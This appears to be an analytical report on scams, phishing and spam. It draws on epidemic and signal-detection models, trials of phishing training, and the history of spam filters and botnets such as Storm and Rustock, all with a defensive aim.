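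Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, fitted both versions to a year of reports from Microsoft's antivirus software. They call broadcast "central source" infection, as when a contaminated website infects its visitors. Of 130 malicious files, 99 fitted the broadcast version better and 31 the transmitted one. They checked the method on 18 files whose route a security expert could work out. It classified all six transmitted files correctly but mistook five of the twelve broadcast files for transmitted ones, so the true share of broadcast files may be even higher. The fits were loose, with an average correlation of 0.30, and the study covered malware, not scams. Still, the results suggest that even among computer "viruses", contagion in the strict sense is less common than the name implies.

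The same study examined 188 files for which Microsoft issued a signature, a rule that lets antivirus software recognise the file. New infections had almost ended after 51 days on average when fewer than about 60% of the vulnerable computers had been infected before the signature was issued, and after 164 days when more had been. Signatures also seemed to work best against broadcast files. A signature protects computers directly, so it does not need herd immunity to work.

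Protecting some people prevents a larger share of account hijackings when criminals use each hijacked account to reach others. Suppose each hijacked account leads to 0.9 further hijackings on average. Each account that criminals break into directly then leads to 10 hijackings in total, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If a random tenth of people become protected, each hijacking leads to only 0.81 more, and criminals also break into a tenth fewer accounts directly. Total hijackings fall by 53%. The same protection against a broadcast scam would cut the number of victims by only 10%, because it would help only the people who are protected.

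Real chains of hijacked accounts seem to be much shorter. Researchers could link only 23 later hijackings to 154 hijacked business email accounts that sent phishing messages in the years before chatbots, or about 0.15 per account. This is a minimum, because it excludes later hijacked accounts that sent no phishing messages. Few of the messages were tailored to their recipients, although the attackers could have read the owners' mail.

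AI could change this, because a program with access to a hijacked account can read old conversations and write a different message to every contact. The reproduction number is roughly the number of contacts messaged times the share who fall for the message. If 300 contacts each have a one in 400 chance of falling for it, the reproduction number is 0.75 and chains die out. If tailoring doubles the success rate, as it nearly doubled clicks in the Braunschweig experiment, the reproduction number becomes 1.5 and the attack spreads by itself. This is the most direct route to runaway harm in any of the models so far, but it is relatively easy to stop, since protecting a third of people would bring the reproduction number down to 1.

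Broadcast scams are more like tetanus. People catch tetanus from bacteria in the environment, not from each other, so vaccinating one person protects nobody else, as *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* points out. Similarly, a scam filter on one phone does not directly protect other phones.

Unlike tetanus bacteria, which can survive without infecting people, scammers need to make money. Protection above the break-even threshold *p*\* therefore shields everyone, because attacks are no longer profitable, but below it the unprotected get no benefit. When an attack spreads from person to person, each additional protected person lowers the risk to others a little. A rise in protection from 40% to 60% can therefore help bystanders against a transmitted attack, but it does not help them against a non-transmitted one if *p*\* is above 60%.

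Cheaper messages raise *p*\*, but they hardly affect the herd immunity threshold of a transmitted attack, because the attack spreads through victims' accounts. That threshold rises only if messages become more convincing or reach more people.

### Warnings as a second contagion

Caution can spread from person to person even when the scam does not. A parent who nearly paid a "Hi mum" scammer tells her friends, and some of them tell others. If people forget the warning after a while, it behaves like an infection with waning immunity and has its own reproduction number, R_w.

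*Oscillations in epidemic models with spread of awareness* (2016) models a disease and awareness of it spreading through the same population. If awareness protects people completely, the aware share settles at 1 − 1/R_w, where R_w is the reproduction number of awareness. This equals the herd immunity threshold for a disease with the same reproduction number, so a warning with a higher reproduction number than a scam that spreads from person to person will eventually stop the scam. Partial protection can still raise how contagious the disease must be to spread, provided the disease could not sustain itself among aware people alone. Awareness works best if it is spreading before the disease arrives.

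Warnings about a new attack usually start late. *A compartmental model for cyber-epidemics* (2022) describes malicious software that spreads unnoticed until one user realises that something is wrong. Awareness then spreads along the same network, and users begin to clean their machines. The more damage a machine can take before its owner notices, the later awareness starts to spread. Scams also vary in how long they go unnoticed. Someone who pays a fake delivery fee may not find out until the bank statement arrives, and can't warn anyone before then.

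Broadcast scams are much harder to stop by word of mouth. The hypothetical scammer who pays 3 cents a message gives up when 94% of people are protected. For caution alone to protect that many people, R_w would have to be about 17, making caution roughly as contagious as measles. At 0.3 cents a message, R_w would have to be about 170.

Fitting such a model to data requires a record of people's awareness as well as of cases. *Lattice Model for Influenza Spreading with Spontaneous Behavioral Changes* (Fierro and Liccardo, 2013) uses both for the 2009 flu pandemic in Italy. Its simulated people can become more careful by having an infected person near them, by hearing from other careful people, or through the mass media and public campaigns. The paper compares the results with a national survey of how worried Italians were. The media and campaigns mattered most for reproducing the survey results,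 and the closer the simulation came to the survey, the better it also matched the number of flu cases.

This is only moderate evidence. The survey began at the peak of the outbreak, so it recorded how worry declined but not how it first spread, and flu dominated the news as few scams do. If scam warnings also spread mostly by broadcast, word of mouth would add less than a model of contagious caution suggests, and the share of careful people would depend on how often banks, governments and journalists repeat the warnings.

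If each unwary person gets *a* effective warnings a year and the effect lasts a year on average, the wary share of the population settles at *a* / (*a* + 1). Reaching 94% through warnings alone would take an effective warning about every 23 days. With a filter that stops 80% of messages, only 70% of people need to be wary, provided the filter works equally well for wary and unwary people, and one effective warning every five months would be enough. If messages cost 0.3 cents instead of 3, 97% of people would need to be wary even with the same filter, which would take an effective warning every eleven days.

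## User suspicion and learning

The warning calculations treated each person as either wary or unwary. Real caution comes in degrees, and more of it is not always better.

### How suspicious a reader should be

Signal detection theory models decisions of this kind. Each message seems more or less suspicious to the reader. Fakes seem more suspicious on average, but a clumsy email from a real employer can seem more suspicious than a polished fake. Like the wasps in the orchid model, the reader can only choose how strict to be, by setting a threshold of suspicion and treating every message above it as fake.

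In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants judged whether invented workplace emails were genuine or phishing. Each additional phishing-like feature lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 32% in genuine emails and raised them by about 46% in phishing emails. For both kinds of email, each additional feature multiplied the odds that participants answered "phishing" by nearly 1.5.

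Another experiment, *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018), gives a rough measure of the overlap. Participants discarded 66% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones. If how suspicious emails look follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, the average phishing email lies about 1.2 standard deviations above the average genuine one. Participants who did better on phishing tended to do worse on genuine email (a correlation of −0.29), so people seem to differ in how suspicious an email must look before they discard it, as well as in skill.

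The best threshold depends on the base rate, the share of incoming messages that are fake. Call it π. If trusting a fake costs the reader *L* on average and losing a genuine message costs *F*, the reader should reject a message when

(chance that a fake looks like this) / (chance that a genuine message looks like this) > (1 − π)/π × *F*/*L*

Suppose a lost genuine message costs £2, as on the invented phone network, and one in 25 people who trust a fake loses £500, so *L* is £20. The table uses the overlap from the 2018 experiment.

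| Per 1,000 messages | 1% are fake | 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the reader trusts | 9 of 10 | 10 of 300 |
| Genuine messages lost | 6 of 990 | 516 of 700 |
| Total cost at the best threshold | £193 | £1,239 |
| Cost of trusting everything | £200 | £6,000 |
| Cost of discarding everything | £1,980 | £1,400 |

The reader should trust almost every message when fakes are rare, including most of the fakes, but should discard nearly three-quarters of genuine messages when 30% of messages are fake. Although the number of fakes has risen thirtyfold, the reader falls for about as many as before. Statistics on scam losses would therefore barely change, even though total losses, including those from discarding genuine messages, are more than six times as high.

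A reader who did not adjust to the share of fakes would do much worse. Someone who always binned 66% of fakes and 22% of genuine messages would lose £504 per 1,000 messages when 1% were fake, which is more than they would lose by trusting every message. They would lose £2,348 when 30% were fake.

Users can also avoid the trade-off by verifying messages. If a phone call to a known number takes a minute and settles whether a message is genuine, it costs 20p at £12 an hour. Checking all 1,000 messages would cost £200, about the same as the best threshold at the 1% rate and far less than the best threshold at 30%. In the 2018 experiment, participants chose to seek more information for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones.

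### When mimics become common

A similar problem arises in Batesian mimicry, where harmless animals copy the warning colours of dangerous ones. The copy protects them only while predators have good reason to avoid the colours. Suppose a predator gets a payoff of 1.2 from eating harmless prey and 0.95 from walking away. If the dangerous prey would kill it (a payoff of 0), it should avoid the colours until 79% of the animals that have them are harmless. If the dangerous prey would only make it slightly ill (a payoff of 0.9), it should stop avoiding them once 17% are harmless.

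In scams, the genuine bank message corresponds to the dangerous animal and the customer to the predator. A customer who can't tell real messages from fake ones at all should trust every message if the fraction of fakes is below *F*/(*F* + *L*), and none if it is above. In the example, this threshold is 9%. A customer with some skill should instead become gradually stricter as fakes become more common, so better imitation makes the best response more abrupt.

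Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, simulated dangerous prey, harmless prey and predators over many generations. Each prey animal has markings, and each predator avoids markings that resemble its own reference pattern. Successful strategies spread much as they do under the replicator rule, and mutations keep introducing new markings and new patterns to avoid.

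At first, predators eat whatever they meet, regardless of its markings. Eventually a mutant predator happens to avoid the markings of the dangerous prey. It does well, its descendants spread, and the markings become a warning. Harmless mutant prey with similar markings then escape predators too and multiply. Predators that avoid the markings miss more and more meals, until a mutant that ignores the warning does better than the rest. The markings lose their meaning, and the cycle starts again.

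The result depends on how wide a range of markings the predators avoid. When the model contains only harmless prey and predators, the predators can escape the mimics if that range is narrow but not if it is wide. Casey and colleagues also had no data on people to compare with the cycle. Their one human example is banknotes, whose issuers have to add new markings periodically because counterfeiters catch up. Banks and courier firms could do something similar, but their customers would have to learn each new sign.

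*Shibboleth* (Goodman, Caines and Foley, 2023) examines whether defenders should work on recognising mimics or on punishing them. In its simulations, 50 insiders meet 50 outsiders who imitate their accent. Accents lie on a ten-step scale, and a single number, *B*, sets both how far outsiders can shift their accents and how wide a range insiders will accept. Outsiders lose fitness when insiders detect them, and insiders lose fitness when they miss one. The simulations ran 500 times per setting, for 200 generations each, and recorded whose accent took over.

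*B* predicted the winner, while the size of the penalty made little difference. With the lowest *B*, the odds that an insider accent took over were 2.57 times those in a model without selection when the penalty was 10, and 2.58 times when it was 100. This is partly due to the design. In the basic version, an outsider who fails and an insider who is deceived receive the same penalty, so raising it helps neither side much. When the two penalties differed, higher penalties sometimes favoured the insiders. Higher penalties also helped in the version where insiders punished lax members of their own group. The model is therefore stronger evidence that recognition matters than that penalties don't matter.

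### Giving up on a channel

In the pessimistic case, people stop reading a channel altogether. When 30% of messages are fake, judging them carefully saves the hypothetical reader £161 per 1,000 messages compared with discarding everything, or 16p each. At £12 an hour, that is worth 48 seconds of attention per message. If half the messages are fake, the saving drops to about 3p per message, or ten seconds. If better writing halves the gap between the average fake and the average genuine message, the saving at the 30% rate falls to about £4 per 1,000 messages.

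If everyone stopped reading texts, scam losses through texts would fall to zero. Scammers would leave too, probably for whichever channel people moved to. But missed deliveries, hospital appointments and real fraud alerts would cost £1,400 per 1,000 messages, and a count of scam victims would not include this cost. Hospitals and banks that could no longer reach people would bear part of it, so each recipient has too little reason to take it into account.

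Lost trust may also be slow to return, because people who no longer open messages cannot notice that the fakes have gone. However, the prediction that people will abandon a channel is based on models and arithmetic, not on counts of people who have done so. Phone companies and platforms also have a commercial reason to prevent this loss of users.

### What phishing training achieves

Ideally, defenders would teach people to tell fake messages from genuine ones, so that they fall for fewer fakes and reject fewer genuine messages. Many employers try this by sending staff simulated phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks.

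The most careful test of phishing training is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, which was either generic or about the email they had fallen for.

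Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the particular email and the person's earlier failures, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). This effect is small compared with the differences between emails. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The annual security course did even less than the training, since employees who had just finished it clicked as often as those who had taken it a year before.

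One reason is that the training reached few people. The median email fooled about 10% of recipients, so about nine in ten saw no training page that month. Of those who did, more than half left within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of sessions. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than those who were shown one but did not finish. This could be because more careful people finish exercises. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself helped, since people who completed a page of tips did not improve in the same way, but the trial did not randomise who completed the training.

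Other trials have had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to a video course, the same course plus exercises, or no training until after the study. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicks, while harder emails raised the click rate from 7.0% to 15.0%. The title slightly overstates the findings, because the firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons, which left only 462 people in the control group. The margin of error is therefore nearly three percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of the size found in San Diego.

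Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month trial with about 14,000 company employees, in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up by the same team, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that merely warned of consequences for failing again. This is what one would expect if training mostly reminds people of the threat, and so lowers their threshold for suspicion, without making them much better at telling phishing from legitimate messages.

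Employees who suspect an email can still protect others by reporting it. In Rozema and Davis's study, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. Security staff who acted on the first report could have removed the message from every inbox. Early reports were about as common without training, so they seem to depend on a few alert people in a large organisation.

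### Inoculation and how long it lasts

An alternative is to teach people the tricks before an attack. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people see a weakened form of the manipulation and an explanation of how it works. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game built on this idea with 3,000 people in India. The game puts players through common scams and then explains the manipulation, such as false urgency or a small request that leads to a larger one.

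The researchers randomly assigned participants to play the inoculation game for about 15 minutes, watch videos and read safety tips for ten minutes, or play an unrelated game. All participants judged five scams and five genuine situations before and after. The inoculation game improved recognition of scams more than the videos and tips did, but both groups also became more suspicious of genuine offers such as cashback rewards. Twenty-one days later, this suspicion had faded in both groups, while the better recognition of scams remained.

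In signal detection terms, the game seems to have lowered people's threshold for suspicion for a few weeks at most and improved their discrimination for longer. That would be the most encouraging result in this literature. But Roy and colleagues call the effect moderate without giving its size, and they did not retest the group that played the unrelated game, so some of the lasting gain could come from practice with the test. Half the situations were also scams, and participants knew they were looking for them, unlike people checking their messages on an ordinary day.

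Three weeks is also short. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared four to five months after training, and in one study they had disappeared after a month.

### Why victims fall again

In the Canadian model of scammers and victims, people become resistant for a while after being scammed. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen, 2025) found the opposite. The study asked 164 people whether they had ever fallen for phishing, then had them judge 28 phishing and 15 genuine emails. Earlier victims had 2.29 times the odds of scoring in the more gullible half. If 40% of the others were in that half, about 60% of the victims would be.

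The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.08 to 4.83. The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram, relied on people's memory of being victims, and counted those who did not know as non-victims. Most importantly, a single survey can't show whether being scammed makes people more susceptible or susceptible people are scammed more often. One reason to suspect the second is that people who spent more time shopping and banking online were also more susceptible, and they probably meet more scams.

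*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tries to separate the two explanations using records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. After clicking on one email, people clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% after not clicking. This is an odds ratio of about 2.5, close to the Pakistani figure.

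Stable differences between people could produce that whole gap. Suppose a tenth of the staff click on 40% of phishing emails, everyone else clicks on 7%, and nobody learns. Those who clicked on the last email would click on the next one 19.8% of the time, and the others 9.2%.

Hydari and colleagues estimated how much of the gap remains after removing such differences. One method adjusts for stable differences between people, using information such as whether they clicked on their first test email, and gives an effect of 1.4 percentage points. A second method also reweights the records to account for how each click changes a person's later history, and gives 7.1 points. They treat the two estimates as lower and upper bounds on how much a click, together with the training page that follows it, affects the chance of another click.

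Hydari and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain 85% to 90% of repeat clicking. That figure depends on their lower bound for the effect of one click on later clicking. At the upper bound, which is their main estimate, stable differences explain only about 39%. Both bounds are above zero, so neither supports the idea that people become safer after a mistake. The effect was 11.1 points when the next email used identical tactics and 4.1 points when none overlapped. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly training page may teach people that clicking is harmless.

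Some training pages did better. Clicking had almost no effect on later clicks when the page explained the emotional trick and urged people to report such emails. But the university did not assign page designs at random, and it used these explanations only with emails that played on curiosity, so the type of email could account for some of the difference.

Some employees are clearly more vulnerable than others, but the San Diego data suggest that these stable differences are modest. Based on the average click rates, if all employees had been equally likely to fall for a given email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once in eight months and about 6% at least three times. In fact, 56% clicked at least once and 9.8% at least three times.

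Stable differences between users make a list of earlier victims valuable to scammers. In the two-group example, writing only to people who clicked last time would nearly double the yield. Whichever explanation is right, past victims are a sensible group for defenders to protect with stronger filters or payment delays.

An employee who clicks on a test email loses nothing, so losing £800 to a "Hi mum" scammer might teach a lesson that a simulation does not. The Pakistani survey asked about real incidents, so it is some evidence against such learning, but the evidence is weak because the survey did not compare people who lost money with people who only clicked.

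### The prevalence effect

People also become worse at spotting fakes when fakes are rare, even if they haven't forgotten anything. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for targets such as a weapon in an X-ray image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* compares a condition where 2% of images contain a target with one where half do. When targets are rare, people report fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, as expected if they need more evidence before reporting a target. They also look at fewer objects in each image before deciding.

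A higher threshold is partly a sensible response to scams becoming rarer. The invented reader's best threshold catches 97% of fakes when 30% of messages are fake, but only 9% when 1% are. A defence that makes scams rarer therefore weakens itself, as happened with the cuckoo hosts.

To see how this affects collective immunity, suppose a scammer gains the £20 that a reader loses by trusting a fake. Scammers send more messages when each one earns more than it costs on average, and fewer when it earns less. Readers always use the best threshold for the current share of fakes. The table shows the equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change, per 1,000 genuine messages. The two costs per message are roughly those of writing by hand and with AI in the Braunschweig experiment.

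| Cost per message | Share the filter blocks | Fakes delivered | Fakes trusted | Genuine messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 (written by a person) | None | 226 | 23 | 539 |
| £2 | 80% | 50 | 25 | 118 |
| 3p (written by AI) | None | 1,668 | 3 | 963 |
| 3p | 80% | 885 | 7 | 894 |
| 3p | 99% | 169 | 25 | 441 |
| 3p | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a filter, cheaper messages cut the number of victims from 23 to 3 because readers discard nearly everything. Each reader makes a reasonable choice, but the result is again an abandoned channel. Better filters at first increase the number of victims, since readers relax as fakes become rarer, but they reduce the total cost because fewer genuine messages are discarded. In the last row, the filter alone makes attacks unprofitable, so readers can trust every message without bringing the scammers back.

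The table assumes that readers know the share of fakes and respond perfectly, that AI-written fakes are no more convincing than human-written ones, and that the filter never blocks a genuine message. Real readers adjust late and unevenly, so the numbers would be different. But the basic result depends only on people becoming less careful as fakes become rare. Collective immunity that relies on readers' judgement then weakens, and attacks return to a steady level.

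Deliberately showing people more fakes might keep them alert. One group of researchers tested seven ways to help people detect rare targets in visual search. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms. Simulated phishing works on the same principle, but one test a month is far too few. An employee who receives 600 emails a month would need about 67 simulated ones for fakes to make up 10% of the total. The visual-search results may also not carry over to email, where the reader has other work to do and a fake can look exactly like a real message.

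### Values for a model

For monthly simulated phishing with training, the San Diego trial supports lowering the chance that a person falls for a fake by about 10%, though a cautious modeller would also try no reduction. The 10% already accounts for forgetting between tests. It hardly changes the economics, lowering the share of people who need protection from 94% to 93.3% for the hypothetical scammer who pays 3 cents a message. For annual courses, the best estimate is no effect.

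Gains from a single session probably last between one and five months. Even if a game like the Indian one halved people's chance of falling for a scam, its effect lasted three months on average, and it reached everyone about once a year, only a fifth of the population would have the benefit at any time, and yield would fall by only 10%.

Hydari and colleagues' bounds imply that clicking once makes a person between 1.15 and 1.8 times as likely to click next time. A model should therefore not make victims immune after an attack. A reasonable starting point is to return them to the susceptible group at once and to include a minority who are permanently easier to fool. People may learn more from real financial losses than from simulated ones, so a modeller could also test a short period of immunity.

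In the model, caution should also rise and fall with the share of messages that are fake, instead of only fading at a fixed rate. The direction of this effect is well supported, but its size in email is unknown. These trials also do not measure the habit of checking through a second channel, since they tested only whether people clicked on a message or recognised it as fake. The benefit of that habit could be much larger than 10%, and the habit should have its own term in the model.

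## Thirty years of spam and spam filters

The trials on users lasted months at most, and the game and epidemic models use largely invented values. Spam provides a much longer test, because email providers and spammers have been reacting to each other since the 1990s. For most of that time, sending a message has cost almost nothing.

### Words, misspellings and pictures

In 1998 roughly one email in ten was spam. Microsoft had recently started work on filters that learn from examples. People sort a collection of messages into spam and genuine mail, and a program counts how often each word occurs in each pile. The simplest method, Naive Bayes, then combines the counts for a new message:

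odds of spam = odds before reading × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Each ratio compares how common the word is in spam with how common it is in genuine mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, "free" is ten times as common in spam as in genuine mail, and "money" is five times as common. The odds that a message with both words is spam are then 50 to 1, or 98%. The method is naive because it treats words as independent, although "free" and "money" often occur together.

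Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled. The filter kept working for many months without an update because spammers had no reason yet to change their wording. They began changing it once filters were common. In the example, adding two words that are each ten times as common in genuine mail as in spam lowers the odds that the message is spam from 50:1 to 1:2. The filter has no count for a misspelling such as "m0ney", so the misspelling doesn't change the odds. Spammers also put invisible code in the middle of a word, so that the reader saw "free" while the filter processed two meaningless fragments.

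Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, tracked these tricks. In 2003, 5% of the spam it received had letters written as numeric codes that the mail program turned back into letters. Genuine senders almost never do this, so Hotmail could easily block it, and by 2004 spammers had stopped. Splitting words was harder to detect, and the share of spam that used it rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

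Providers responded by constantly retraining their filters. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and its engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Methods that adjust the weights of all the words together let through up to half as much spam as Naive Bayes. But spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of Hotmail introducing them, even though those techniques had worked well on years of past spam.

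Filters trained on the latest spam did much better than filters trained on mail a few weeks old. But when testers ran old and new types of filter on old and new collections of email, the age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters worked. Spammers may therefore have been rotating their tricks without getting better at evasion overall, as in a Red Queen contest.

Another kind of filter looks for copies of known spam, whatever the words mean. Providers set up trap accounts that nobody uses for genuine mail and block anything closely resembling what arrives there. To beat both kinds, a spammer needs wording that gets past the learning filter and has to vary it in every copy. For a while, spammers did this by putting the advert in a picture and surrounding it with harmless random text, because software that reads text in images was too slow to run on every incoming message.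 The first such emails stayed small by only linking to the picture. When many providers blocked linked pictures, spammers embedded them, which used more bandwidth. Providers learned to recognise a picture that turned up in millions of messages, and spammers then altered every copy slightly or cut it into pieces that the mail program put back together.

### Addresses, botnets and proof of identity

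A sender can disguise a message's content more easily than the address of the machine that sends it, so blacklists list the numerical internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, and mail servers can refuse their messages. Most lists updated hourly, and some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages in the hour before a block. Others rented botnets, which are networks of home computers that specialists had infected with malicious software. The rent was $3 per computer per month in one case, and it gave spammers addresses with no history of sending spam.

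In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a large botnet of the time, and measured how quickly its computers were blacklisted. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. This is a very short adaptation lag, but only some mail servers refused nearly everything from a listed computer, while others accepted as much as before. A listed computer also typically dropped off the list and returned to it several times.

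Email was designed without a check on the sender's name, so anyone could write a bank's address in the "From" line. Two standards from the mid-2000s addressed this. Under SenderID, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks it. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiver can verify. At first spammers used SenderID more than genuine senders did, because they could register their own domains and authenticate them. By 2007 nearly 40% of genuine mail complied with SenderID.

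Authentication prevents outsiders from using a bank's exact domain and gives a filter a name to attach a reputation to, but it does not identify spam. A criminal can still register a domain that looks like the bank's.

### Votes, CAPTCHAs and stolen accounts

Webmail providers built senders' reputations largely from users' votes. When enough people mark a sender's messages as spam, the filter moves that sender's mail to the junk folder for everyone, and "not spam" votes have the opposite effect. Spammers exploited this by opening accounts, sending spam to them and marking it as genuine. In *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao describe 1.1 million of these sleeper accounts at a webmail provider.

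Providers tried to make such accounts expensive with CAPTCHAs, puzzles of distorted letters that people could read but programs at the time mostly could not. Spammers hired people to solve them. Competition among the solving services cut the price from about $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about $1 in 2009. If each account took one puzzle, 1.1 million sleeper accounts would have cost $11,000 at the first price and $1,100 at the second. CAPTCHAs still worked as designed, but cheap labour had removed most of their deterrent effect.

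A new account has no reputation, and a provider can limit how many messages the account sends. Spammers therefore began to hijack real people's accounts. A hijacked account has years of normal use and a list of contacts who trust its owner. Criminals often get the password by phishing, so better spam filters made phishing more valuable.

### What a spam campaign earned

The infiltration of Storm also produced one of the few direct measurements of yield. Storm's infected computers fetched their orders through intermediate machines in the botnet. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these intermediates and changed the links in the emails that passed through to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The recipients would have got the spam anyway. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another told people a friend had sent them a postcard and that they had to run a program to see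 it. On the real site, that program would have added their computer to the botnet.

| | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 |
| Emails sent per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

The 28 purchases were only attempted, because the copied pharmacy showed an error page at checkout. With so few events, chance could have put the measured rate a third or more above or below the true rate. The researchers warn strongly against using their rates for other campaigns.

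The difference between the columns is still too large to be chance. Per email sent, the fake postcard succeeded 47 times as often as the pharmacy advert. One in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the unknown program, while one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something. The postcard is social engineering and the advert mostly is not, so the yield of ordinary spam is probably a poor guide to the yield of scams. But running a program feels free to the victim, so a scam that asks for money may do worse than the postcard.

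Filters stopped almost everything that reached the big providers. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let roughly one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Yahoo one in 58,000, while Hotmail let none through. Many small mail domains seemed to have no effective protection. People in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria visited the sites at the highest rates and Americans at the lowest. Kanich and colleagues attribute most of these differences to filters and user education, because most countries had similar relative interest in the two kinds of spam.

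The pharmacy purchases would have come to $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimate that they saw about 1.5% of Storm, which puts revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day. A spammer selling through a pharmacy's affiliate scheme would have kept about half. Hiring someone else to send the emails would have cost over $25,000 at the market price of just under $80 per million, about 20 times the spammer's share of the sales the researchers saw. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners were sending their own pharmacy spam, and that their profit margins may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt them.

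### Shutting down Rustock

In March 2011 Microsoft directly attacked Rustock, a botnet that was then the world's most active source of spam. It had persuaded a federal judge to let it seize the servers that controlled the botnet and reroute their internet addresses (Krebs on Security, 2011). On 16 March two US marshals arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City with two forensic experts and a Microsoft lawyer.

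Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) reports that the Rustock botnet had been sending up to 13.8 billion emails a day, and that world spam fell by a third between 15 and 17 March. Another botnet, Bagle, soon became the most active. Silicon UK reports that spam fell from 52 billion to 33 billion messages a day, but that the total for March was only about 2% lower than before. A one-third fall lasting half the month should have reduced the monthly total by about a sixth. Symantec attributed the gap to other botnets sending more, although a busy first half of the month could also explain some of it.

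This looks like the equilibrium story, in which removing one attacker leaves the profit for the next, but the following year fits it less well. *Rustock Botnet* (2012), a release by the German email security company eleven, reports that spam in February 2012 was 61.2% lower than a year earlier, about the same level as just after the shutdown. The company's customers had probably received an unusually large share of Rustock's spam, since their spam fell by over 60% within a day of the shutdown. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the shutdown from everything else that changed in a year.

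If the lower level did last, profits must have been too low to pay for a replacement botnet of the same size, which would fit the thin margins at Storm. A raid may do more lasting damage to a business that barely breaks even than to a very profitable one, which others may step in to replace.

### The cost of a contained problem

By about 2010 the contest between spammers and filters had settled. About 88% of all email was spam, but only 1.8% to 3% of that spam reached an inbox. Assuming every genuine message arrived, between one in nine and one in six messages in the average inbox was spam.

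Reiley and Rao estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, counting both the defences and the time people spent on spam that got through. Spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost around $100 for every dollar they earned. The true ratio is higher, because the cost figure covers only the United States while the revenue figure covers the whole world.

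That burden also favoured big providers. A filter needs huge numbers of recent messages and votes, but then protecting one more customer costs little. Over the years before 2012, the share of email at the three largest providers rose from 55% to nearly 85%. The figure seems to describe webmail users rather than all email addresses, because only 17% of the addresses on Storm's lists in 2008 belonged to Hotmail, Yahoo or Gmail. Filtering was only one reason people moved, but the move put most webmail users behind a few well-funded filters. The cuckoo and game models leave out this kind of email provider.

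### Do better filters reduce spam or provoke it?

Filters clearly reduced the amount of spam people saw. Economists have disagreed about whether filters also reduced the amount spammers sent, which matters to anyone with a weak filter.

*The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) models spammers who each choose how many messages to send to users, some with good filters and some with bad ones. A small share of users would buy one spam product a year, and each message that arrives has a small chance of persuading them. A higher cost per message always reduces the total sent. A better filter always reduces the spam its own users receive, but the total sent can rise because a spammer who still wants to reach those users has to send more. Users whose filters have not improved then receive more spam.

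The example below applies their formulas to invented values and a single spammer. One user in 500 is a potential buyer who would spend $50, and each message that reaches a potential buyer has a 1% chance of persuading them. At first every filter lets through half of all spam. Then half the users get a filter that lets through only a tenth.

| Per user per year | At 0.0025 cents a message | At 0.025 cents a message |
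|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 600, rising to 850 | 139, falling to 43 |
| Received with the new filter | 300, falling to 85 | 69, falling to 4 |
| Received with the old filter | 300, rising to 425 | 69, falling to 21 |

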